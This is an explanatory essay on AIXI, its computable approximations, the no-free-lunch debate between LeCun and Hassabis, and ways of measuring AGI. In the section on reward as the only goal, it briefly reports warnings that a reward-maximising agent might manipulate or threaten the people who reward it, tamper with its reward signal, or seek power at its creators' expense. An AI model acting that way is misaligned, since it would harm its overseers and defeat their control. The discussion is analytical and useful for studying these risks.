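- Each Σ(oᵢrᵢ) averages over the observations and rewards that might come back on one turn, and each max(aᵢ) selects the best action for that turn. The two alternate, much as Deep Blue alternated between its own moves and the opponent's, except that AIXI expects an average reply instead of the worst one.
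- argmax returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes it, sees what happens and starts again.

AIXI searches like the delivery robot, but it has no map, so it searches over possible worlds as well as possible actions. Each possible world is represented by a program, and AIXI learns by discarding the programs that fail to predict what it observes. The programs are deterministic, but a mixture of them can represent a world that involves chance.

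The rule also determines when the agent explores. Suppose AIXI can go left or right, and only two programs still match its history, one 3 bits long and the other 4 bits long. Going left always gives a reward of 0 under the 3-bit program and 1 under the 4-bit program, while going right gives 0.5 under both. The shorter program has twice the weight, so left has a one-in-three chance of giving a reward. With one turn remaining, the expected reward is 0.33 for left and 0.5 for right, so AIXI goes right. With three turns remaining, it can try left once, then stay with left if it gets a reward and switch to right if it doesn't. The expected total is (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 1) = 1.67, compared with 1.5 for going right three times, so AIXI tries left.

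AIXI needs very little data for some problems that no computer could solve in practice. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher that anyone could break by finding the two prime factors of a large public number. A short program can find the factors by trial and then decode the message, so AIXI would need almost no experience to read it. The program would take far too long to run, but AIXI's definition allows unlimited computing time, even though AIXI has only one lifetime in which to act. Hutter considers this separation of data from computation one of his key insights.

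No agent can do well in every environment. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. An agent has no evidence about which environment it is in before it acts, so it must fail completely in one of them. AIXI is therefore optimal only for the weighted average of environments.

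### Why nobody can run AIXI

Some programs run forever without printing the next observation. Adding up the weights exactly for AIXI would require identifying these programs, which would mean solving the halting problem. A computer can instead run all the programs for longer and longer and keep revising its choice of action. If the agent has a finite lifetime and a suitable way of breaking ties, the choice eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when it has. Hutter calls a rule for choosing actions "limit-computable" if it can be computed in this way.

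AIXI plans to the end of its life, so its tree of futures would be unmanageable even if the weights were known. If the delivery robot had no map and could observe only "moved" or "blocked", each turn would multiply the number of futures by eight (four moves times two observations). Ten turns would produce about a billion futures, compared with about a million plans on a known map.

Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per turn. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the future reward. AIXItl works as follows:

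1. Before the first turn, it checks every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps each program that provably never overestimates its reward.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. On each turn, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps each and takes the action with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a program that always printed an enormous estimate would always be chosen. There are about 2ˡ programs to run, so each turn takes about t × 2ˡ steps, and the factor 2ˡ is as serious a problem here as in universal search. The initial search through proofs usually takes even longer, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

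AIXItl is at least as good as any agent within the same limits, judged by the rewards they can prove they will get. This comparison leaves out agents that act well but can't prove it. AIXItl may also choose a different program on each turn, which then has to continue a plan it didn't begin. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's game of chess halfway through.

### A small AIXI that ran

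*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presented the first version of AIXI that was practical to compute. The system replaced the set of all possible programs with a weighted mixture of prediction trees, which forecast the next bit of experience from the most recent bits, and still gave simpler trees more weight. It also replaced the complete tree of futures with a Monte Carlo tree search that sampled some of them. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) explains both changes at length. David Silver, one of the system's developers, later used the same family of search methods in AlphaGo.

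The agent started without the rules of any game and had to learn how each one worked by trial and error. In one called Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent can listen before opening a door, which loses it 1 point and correctly reveals where the tiger is 85% of the time. It gains 10 points for finding the gold and loses 100 for finding the tiger. After listening once, it would lose 6.5 points on average by opening the door that seems safe. If it listens again and hears the same thing, the chance that the door is safe rises to about 97%, and opening it gains about 6.7 points on average.

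MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, came close to optimal play in eight small games, including noughts and crosses against a random opponent and a three-card poker game. The experience it needed ranged from 2,500 turns for a maze to 5 million for the poker game. Choosing a move took 0.1 to 12.6 seconds on a 2010-era workstation. In a version of Pacman that hid most of the maze, it learned to look for food, avoid walls and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill.

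This one program could learn several tasks, but people helped it, as they later helped AlphaZero. For each game they chose how many past bits it could use, how many turns ahead it planned and how quickly it stopped exploring at random. It also learned a separate model for each game. A tree limited to the last 96 bits can't represent a rule that depends on anything earlier, so the system lost most of AIXI's generality.

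When the researchers replaced the search with a simpler planner that tried each possible next action and then continued at random, the results in most games hardly changed. The exception was a harder version of Tiger, in which the agent has to stand up before opening a door but can hear the tiger only while sitting. In that game, the agent averaged a reward of 3.97 a turn with the full search and -0.97 with the simpler planner. The researchers thought that most of their test games depended more on an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

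### Optimal agents after AIXI

Later systems for harder games, such as MuZero, learned their models with neural networks instead of prediction trees. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still lists practical approximations of AIXI as a key area of interest. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the theory mainly as a reference point, treating universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum that passes through human-level AI and superintelligence.

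An agent can also be optimal in this sense without planning. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, note that all earlier agents proven optimal used an explicit model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, has no such model and directly predicts how much reward will follow each action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but occasionally acts at random. They proved that, under a condition discussed below, AIQI can eventually come as close to the best possible performance as its designer likes.

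An agent can also score high on Legg and Hutter's measure without searching. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a discounted version of the measure, in which late rewards hardly count. On this version, an agent that looked up AIXI's choices in a table for enough early turns, then acted arbitrarily, would score almost as high as AIXI. The table would be impossibly large, but Υ, like Wentworth's definition of search, leaves open how an agent gets its results. Legg and Hutter reply to critics who raise such tables that an agent able to succeed in so many environments is what they want, however it works inside.

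Together these results undermine the popular account's inference that a generally capable agent must search, at least as a matter of logic. AIXI searches by definition, but an agent with unlimited size or experience could match its results without searching. Kim and Lee's guarantee applies in the limit of endless experience, so it doesn't establish whether a planner would learn faster.

### The choice of reference machine

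The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity is relative to a reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes any string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. The difference hardly matters for a long string, but 20 bits change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

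If a reference machine had the rules of chess built in, chess might have a complexity of 2 bits and the first environment in the toy case might have a complexity of 10 bits. The specialist would then score 0.25 and the weak learner about 0.063, which reverses their order.

Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI itself can behave very badly with an unfortunate choice of machine. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as always going left, they construct a machine on which AIXI assigns a high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once it does anything else. While AIXI goes left, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so no evidence ever lowers that probability. It will try something else only if the expected reward from going left is close to zero.

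"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI expect to lose all future reward if it departs from a particular policy. In a task that rewards correct predictions of bits, this prior could keep AIXI following a policy that gets one bit in three right, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. AIXI defined with one universal Turing machine can therefore score close to the minimum on an intelligence measure defined with another, and some machine gives a nearly perfect score to an agent that does nothing.

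Another proof of AIXI's merits also turned out to be weak. Hutter had shown that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that the same is true of every policy, however foolish, because for any policy there are environments that reward it and penalize other policies. They concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory".

Legg and Hutter had anticipated part of the problem. They proposed using only simple reference machines, and thought that the order of their example agents wouldn't change much between natural choices. A machine with a dogmatic prior is clearly unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One could require that the machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs, but then someone has to choose the standard. Half of this requirement may also be easy to meet.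 A dogmatic machine that keeps AIXI on the policy unless its expected reward falls below 0.1 needs just four extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine.

A different remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favouring probable ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. This eventually exposes a false dogma. But Leike and Hutter warn that an agent may have to explore excessively to guarantee long-run success, and may take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can even meet the usual standard by entering a trap, a state in which it can no longer affect its rewards, because every action there is technically optimal.

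The objection shows that Υ is not an objective scale. The table learner should still score higher than random actions on any ordinary machine, but how two very different systems rank, such as a person and a language model, might depend on which machine we chose.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI and its environment are separate machines that exchange messages. In Hutter's diagram, each has a private memory that the other can't read or change. A real robot's computer is part of the world, so heat or water can damage it and people can reprogram it. AIXI can't exactly model being part of its world, because every world it considers is a program, and no program can contain AIXI, which isn't computable. For the same reason, it can't fully model a second AIXI.

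In Hutter's practical version of the problem, a robot may work perfectly until its battery is flat and then never act again, so it can't learn from the mistake. He suggests that such a robot would need some built-in skills or a protected childhood, as animals do.

Researchers have partly repaired the theory. An agent's possible explanations must include a true one, a condition called a grain of truth, and this is difficult to arrange when the true explanation has to describe the agent itself. AIQI faces the same difficulty because its future rewards depend on its own later choices. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the theory for agents that are part of the world they predict. These are good answers to the logical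 problem, but no one could build a machine that implements them.

### Reward as the only goal

Legg and Hutter use reward because it assumes little about the agent. An examiner can't explain a task to a rat, but can reward it with food. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a disadvantage, which is that the agent has to work out what the task is while also trying to solve it. A user could give the delivery robot a new destination, but to redirect AIXI they would have to change what the environment rewards and wait for AIXI to learn the change.

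An agent that maximises reward may also interfere with the source of that reward. Hutter wrote in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. If no people were involved, it might tamper with the reward signal directly. He thought AIXI would probably avoid this when it endangered its long-term survival, as most people avoid hard drugs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose.

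That paper extends AIXI to objectives other than reward by letting a utility function rank whole histories of actions and observations. Legg and Hutter had mentioned a related fix, a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. Either change makes the theory more general, but someone still has to specify the right objective.

### From a definition to a test

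Legg and Hutter admit that their definition of universal intelligence isn't yet a practical test. They suggest generating random programs, using each one as an environment, and weighting the agent's results by the program's length. Another option is to start with the shortest programs and move on to longer ones, resetting the agent's memory each time so that it can't learn the order. A finite sample can only estimate Υ, and nobody can compute K exactly. Legg and Hutter compare this to testing for randomness, where statistical tests are useful even though no set of them can detect every possible pattern.

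One way round the second problem is to replace K with Levin's measure of complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and, unlike K, is computable. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test uses it to grade sequence puzzles. For example, "a, d, g, j, _" (the answer is m) has a complexity of 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _" (the answer is g) has a complexity of 12 because it interleaves two sequences. Each puzzle has one explanation that is much simpler than the rest, so the choice of reference machine matters less.

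Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues have given the C-test to people, with plausible results, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a version referenced to language models. Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-test is that it is passive. The next letter is the same whatever the candidate answers, so the test can't show whether a system would learn to climb the slide.

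## Whether the no free lunch theorem rules out general intelligence

The no free lunch theorems show that if every possible problem counts equally, all methods of searching or learning do equally well on average. Some methods can score higher than others on Legg and Hutter's measure only because it gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Yann LeCun and others have concluded from the theorems that no intelligence can be truly general, but Demis Hassabis thinks they have misunderstood the word "general".

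### The theorem for search

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the theorem for search in 1997. They considered searches for the best value among a finite number of places. A search has no information about a place until it checks it, and it never checks the same place twice. After any given number of checks, all such searches perform equally well on average across every possible way of assigning values to places.

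An example with three boxes shows why. Each box is either empty or contains a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. One search opens the boxes from left to right. Another starts on the right, then opens the left box if it found a coin and the middle box if it didn't. After two boxes, each search has found at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements. No rule for choosing boxes can do better, because whichever box a search opens next, exactly half of the arrangements that match what it has seen so far have a coin there.

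A climber in fog can usually find high ground by walking uphill. But the theorem implies that, averaged over all possible landscapes, walking downhill works just as well, because in nearly all of them the height of one spot is unrelated to the height of the next. The theorem does not apply to Levin's universal search, because its problems come with a short program for checking answers, while most ways of assigning heights to spots have no description shorter than the full list.

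### The theorem for learning

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a simple counting argument to prove the no free lunch theorem for a learner that sees some examples and has to predict the rest.

Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has observed the outputs for m of them. Each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k outputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations. If we fix the output of one unobserved input, n − m − 1 inputs remain free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions fit, whichever output we choose. Any prediction for that input is therefore right for exactly one in k of the functions that fit the observations.

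In their example, the inputs and outputs of a function f are whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, about 288 quintillion. Each of the 19 possible values of f(0) occurs in 19¹⁵ of them, about 15 quintillion.

Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so f(0) = 0. But another rule also fits:

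f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where the arithmetic wraps round at 19, as a clock's does at 12. The added product is zero at all three observed inputs, and the rule gives f(0) = 9.

A small set of rules is less likely than a large one to contain a rule that fits by accident, but a learner can't use size alone to decide which small set to choose. There are 361 straight lines in this arithmetic and 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Only one of the lines fits the observations, while 19 of the polynomials do, one for each possible value of f(0), so a learner that considers all the polynomials knows nothing about f(0). However, there are also 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and only one of those fits too, the rule that predicts 9.

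Checking predictions against extra examples doesn't solve the problem either. A learner could pick functions at random until one also matched, say, f(2) and f(15). But the functions that pass this check still include every combination of outputs for the remaining inputs, each equally often.

To do better than chance, a learner needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that lead it to prefer one prediction over others that fit the same data. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that can learn anything without making assumptions. It applies to narrow systems too, since a chess program can't learn from its games without assuming that similar positions have similar values.

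### Why experience can't supply the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same counting argument to show that a learner can't get its bias from experience. By this argument, even if the last thousand functions were all straight lines, the learner has no reason to expect the next one to be.

There are 19¹⁹ functions from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, about 2 × 10²⁴. If each one is numbered, a series of problems is itself a function, from each position in the series to the number of the function that appears there. A learner that has solved a thousand problems has observed a thousand values of this larger function and has to predict the next. Among all the series that fit those values, each of the 2 × 10²⁴ functions comes next equally often. The philosopher David Hume raised the same difficulty in the 18th century, when he argued that past experience gives no logical guarantee about the future.

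The no free lunch theorem applies to evolution too. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Every day brings one input, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three inputs correctly. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 passes a test on a new input, the same fraction as without any selection.

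Real evolution didn't start from such a population, because simple chemical mechanisms arise more often than complicated ones. Selection can enormously enlarge even a very small bias, as long as the bias gives the right rule some extra weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one creature in a million is born with the rule "return the input" and the rest have functions spread evenly over all the possibilities. On the fourth day about 6% survive, hardly better than chance. After tests on six different inputs, creatures with the right rule make up 98% of the survivors.

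### LeCun, Hassabis and the optic nerve

In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that there can never be a completely general intelligence, because any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He connects this with the fact that, by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random and only a tiny number of things are simple. He says evolution shaped human intelligence around what was useful for survival. His evidence includes a $30 gadget that can beat its owner at chess.

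The argument became a public quarrel in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun dismissed the concept on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*, 2025). He said that people think of themselves as general, but "it's simply an illusion".

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from. His main claim was that both brains and AI foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) could in theory learn anything computable with enough resources, and he called both approximate Turing machines. He also thought it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

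LeCun answered that efficiency matters as well as theoretical power. A trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, but would be hopelessly slow at most of them. He also compared the number of possible recognition tasks with the number a brain could represent. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so if each is either on or off, it can carry 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible signals, or about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰. A recognition task assigns yes or no to each signal, so there are 2 to the power of 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ possible tasks. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, could represent at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ of them, a negligible fraction.

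The arithmetic is right, but it applies to any machine that could exist. A computer that stored one bit in every atom of the observable universe would have about 10⁸⁰ bits and could still represent practically none of the tasks. No one would need the tasks it couldn't represent, since a typical task in LeCun's count has no pattern and can only be specified by listing all 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ answers. If "specialised" means unable to do most of these tasks, then everything is specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes a person from a chess program.

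Hassabis's claim has a different weakness, which is that no computer can learn every computable pattern from examples, even with unlimited time, memory and data. An old laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, as the opening section pointed out, but discovering a program from examples is harder than running it. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always adding the opposite of the bit it predicts. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, yet the sequence is computable, because anyone can run the predictor to work out the next bit. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, and it also applies to brains if a computer could in principle simulate them.

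The claim is easier to defend if "learning" includes instruction. A teacher could explain how the sequence was built, and a student with enough paper could then continue it. Hassabis may have meant only that a person could learn any computable task with the right teaching. That is plausible, but the theorem was never an objection to it, because the teacher supplies the information that the examples lack.

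### The case for specialisation

In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, used the argument to say that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality and instead build specialist systems that learn quickly.

Some people call humans general because an educated adult can do a wide range of things, or because a person can train for almost any occupation. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because the lists of tasks and occupations contain only what humans do. Evolution made walking easy for us and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Some animals can find their way by echo, which people do poorly if at all. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that we don't notice such gaps because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

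They then ask whether existing definitions of AGI are feasible, consistent and possible to assess. Definitions based on human abilities or valuable work are inconsistent, since they call a limited set of tasks "general". OpenAI's definition is also impossible to assess, because the list of tasks to check keeps growing. Legg and Hutter's definition, which covers all computable environments, is infeasible.

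The argument about feasibility rests on the no free lunch theorem and on a simpler point about energy. A system with finite energy can devote it to a few tasks or spread it over many. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the share for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them.

This is true if the tasks have nothing in common, but not if one piece of knowledge serves many tasks. Beth's map of 400 blocks, for example, served 48,620 trips, so her effort per trip was tiny. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. They add that it can do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity in a network or pull its parameters in different directions. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and can't be determined from the theorem.

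The objection to Legg and Hutter's measure is also weaker than it seems. The measure gives much more weight to simple environments, so an agent can score well without dividing its effort equally among all environments.

Goldfeder and colleagues also draw on biology and business. Natural selection tends to favour organisms that suit their surroundings closely, and competition removes companies that fall below the standard of their market. They expect the same of AI, and cite AlphaFold, a system built to predict the structures of proteins, as an example of what concentrating on one problem can achieve. They doubt that a system which also had to fold laundry would match it. Some large models do handle many tasks by sending each input to a different part of the network, but Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation inside the model. That makes their claim hard to refute, since they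 could describe almost any successful general-purpose model in the same way. (A later section compares the results of specialists and general-purpose models.)

They distinguish this from building expert knowledge into a system. They agree with the AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a subject. In their view, engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but the model should still specialize in proteins.

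Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as an alternative goal. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new skills rather than by a list of skills it already has. They think the most promising route is to learn general knowledge from unlabelled data, build world models for planning, and combine specialised modules, though the definition of SAI doesn't require any of this.

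Speed of learning is a sensible measure, but the no free lunch theorem applies to it too. Averaged over all possible tasks, no system learns faster than any other. SAI avoids this problem by counting only tasks that people can do or that are useful, though Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful". A definition of AGI could restrict its tasks in the same way. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that SAI is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. They object mainly to his calling it general and to his using humans as the benchmark. By the second of the three readings in the opening section, SAI would be one of the most general systems anyone has proposed.

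### A bias towards short programs

The usual reply to the theorem is that real problems aren't a random sample of all possible problems. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real data tends to have simple structure and that machine learning models tend to prefer such structure. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute this, but point out that the argument relies on past success, which, for the reason given above, can't justify a bias. Their own reply compares learners with each other and makes no assumption about the world.

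It starts from Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. AIXI uses a version of this method to predict its environment. Both give a program of l bits an initial weight of 2⁻ˡ. The forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts, and programs that predict badly lose weight as data comes in.

The guarantee for Solomonoff induction takes only a few lines to derive. The loss on each forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 1/2 therefore loses 1 bit, a forecast of 1/4 loses 2 bits, and a forecast that is certain and right loses nothing. Suppose some 20-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly. Since that program has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the weighted average gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰. The total loss is then at most 20 bits, even if the sequence is a million bits long, whereas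 giving every bit an even chance would lose a million bits. In general, the total loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most l bits, where l is the length of the predictor's program.

The familiar difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with the right abbreviations, the rule that predicts f(0) = 9 would be shorter than f(x) = x. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring how accessible a program is from an "information vantage point", which is everything the learner can already consult. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with a short command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title. They model the vantage point as a computer that can look things up in a fixed store, such as a snapshot of the web, and count a program as short if it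 is short for that computer.

This distinguishes the two rules. A programmer could easily write a learner that settles on f(x) = x after seeing only that f(4) = 4. Nobody could write one that finds the other rule that early, except by luck, because that rule contains the numbers 8 and 11, and the programmer would have to know the later observations in advance.

Ebtekar and colleagues' main theorem bounds regret, which is how much more a predictor loses than a rival does on the same data. The regret of Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point is at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's program contains and that wasn't already available, plus a small constant. Padding the rival's program with a billion random digits doesn't help it, because the digits contain no information about the data. A program that lists next year's football results could win easily, but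 nobody can write it yet. They also prove that no short program can be expected to create such information, even using random numbers.

The no free lunch theorem still holds, so Solomonoff induction does no better than chance on most of the 288 quintillion functions. Ebtekar and colleagues can't guarantee that it will predict our world well, only that nobody could knowingly have chosen a much better predictor. Their result also implies that a specialist can't predict much better than a general predictor that has the same data and everything the specialist's designers knew, though the specialist may need far less computation.

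The theory's main limit is the computation it requires. Solomonoff induction is incomputable because of the halting problem, and an approximation that runs all programs in parallel slows down exponentially with the length of the program it has to match. LeCun's point about efficiency therefore still holds. The bound also applies only to predictors that state probabilities, which lets them hedge. If Solomonoff induction has to give a single answer each time, there is a sequence on which it gets every bit wrong, while one of the two constant predictions, "always 0" or "always 1", would be right at least half the time. No computer could produce this sequence, so it may never arise in practice, but Ebtekar and colleagues haven't yet proved a bound that deals with it.

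The link to real neural networks is preliminary. A large enough network can represent almost any function, but so can a detailed enough histogram, so this doesn't explain why networks predict well. They also need a bias towards some functions over others. One encouraging result is that functions a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible parameter settings, so a random choice among the settings that fit the data favours simpler functions. Researchers have also trained networks on the output of random programs, and these networks learned to approximate Solomonoff induction. Matching the training examples doesn't determine a network's behaviour on new inputs, so these networks must have had some useful bias of their own. Whether that bias favours short programs in general, and whether ordinary training preserves it, are open questions.

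### Words and facts

Much of the quarrel between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". LeCun reserves it for systems that can handle every possible problem, which no system can do. Hassabis uses it for systems that have no fixed list of tasks, even if they can't solve every problem. Neither denies the theorem. LeCun told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain. Hassabis said in January 2026 that then-current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

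LeCun and Hassabis do seem to disagree about how far human learning extends beyond what evolution prepared us for. Chess is poor evidence for LeCun's view, because people can learn the game even though losing to machines shows they aren't the best possible players. Hassabis's examples of chess, science and aircraft are better evidence of breadth, since none of them existed while the brain was evolving. But they are also a biased sample, because people invent games they can play.

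A fairer test would use tasks that nobody chose for their suitability. Suppose someone shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way. A person would probably never learn to recognise faces in them. A simple neural network that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer would learn as well from the shuffled photographs as from the originals, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. People are more specialised than the network on this task, as LeCun would expect. But the specialisation does them little harm, because the images they see in daily life aren't shuffled, and it probably helps them learn real faces from fewer examples.

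Another factual question is whether language models can become general in Hassabis's sense. LeCun thinks they can't on their own, because a pure language model has to be trained for the situations it will meet and doesn't search for answers. He accepts that some systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, but he considers this a primitive form of search and doesn't count them as pure language models. The Decoder later reported his view that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. The theorem implies that no system can do this without some bias from elsewhere, such as evolution, design or training on other problems.

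## Measuring generality by breadth and by speed of learning

No finite system can learn everything, but one system can still be much more general than another. The two main measures of generality are how many kinds of task a system does well now and how quickly it learns a new one.

### Levels and degrees

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a table of levels of AGI. Its rows grade performance against people. An "emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" one at least the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The table has one column for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and another for general systems, which do a wide range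 of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

In their table, Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue as a virtuoso narrow system and AlphaZero as a superhuman one, but ChatGPT as only an emerging general system. The table therefore separates breadth from quality, which the popular account tends to conflate.

A system gets a level in the general column only if it reaches that level on most tasks. ChatGPT could write a competent short essay, but it was rated "emerging" because it was weaker at most other tasks. Under this rule, a system could be rated "expert" if it were an expert at 60% of tasks and useless at the rest. Morris and colleagues also left the list of tasks open, so it is hard to check whether a system has reached a level on most of them.

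In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel replaced the two columns with five degrees of generality, from an agent with a single speciality to a fully general one. They grade an agent's autonomy, its power to affect its surroundings and the complexity of its goals on separate scales. A driverless taxi can therefore be highly autonomous without being general.

### Ten domains and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures breadth as a percentage. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores ten domains of ability, each worth 10 points. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on ability tests and which underlies most modern IQ tests.

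| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zero for storage means that neither model could reliably keep what it had recently experienced, such as the gist of a story or a user's corrections. Two of the domains, storage and on-the-spot reasoning, also measure learning, so the score isn't purely a count of existing skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes working out an unstated rule from feedback.

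The definition specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two examiners may well arrive at different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves unclear whether a system passes if it performs well only when somebody prompts it.

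The total also depends on which abilities count. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains that the same theory recognises, including touch and smell. They did this deliberately, to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory for its own measure of breadth, but gives sensorimotor skill half the weight, so a system without a body could score at most 50%.

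### What an average hides

Each domain contributes at most 10 points, so excellent mathematics can't make up for missing memory, and only a system with no gaps reaches 100%. Below 100%, the total doesn't distinguish a system that is mediocre in every domain from one that is excellent in half of them and very poor in the rest.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the scores. It uses the generalised mean,

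AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where each s is a domain score and p controls how far a strong domain can offset a weak one. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another gets 50, 30 and 18 on these three measures, while a system that scores 50 in both gets 50 on all of them. Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then falls from 58%, its total in the first published version, to 24%, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%.

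The argument for the stricter measure is that abilities depend on each other. Someone who can't hold a problem in mind can't reason about it for long, so the weakest ability may limit all the rest. But a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%. Replacing zeros with 1% would make it about 39%. Raising the memory storage score from 0 to 30% would lift the geometric mean above 50%, although the ordinary average would gain only 3 points. The measure should penalise the gap, but its exact value depends heavily on one domain and an arbitrary constant.

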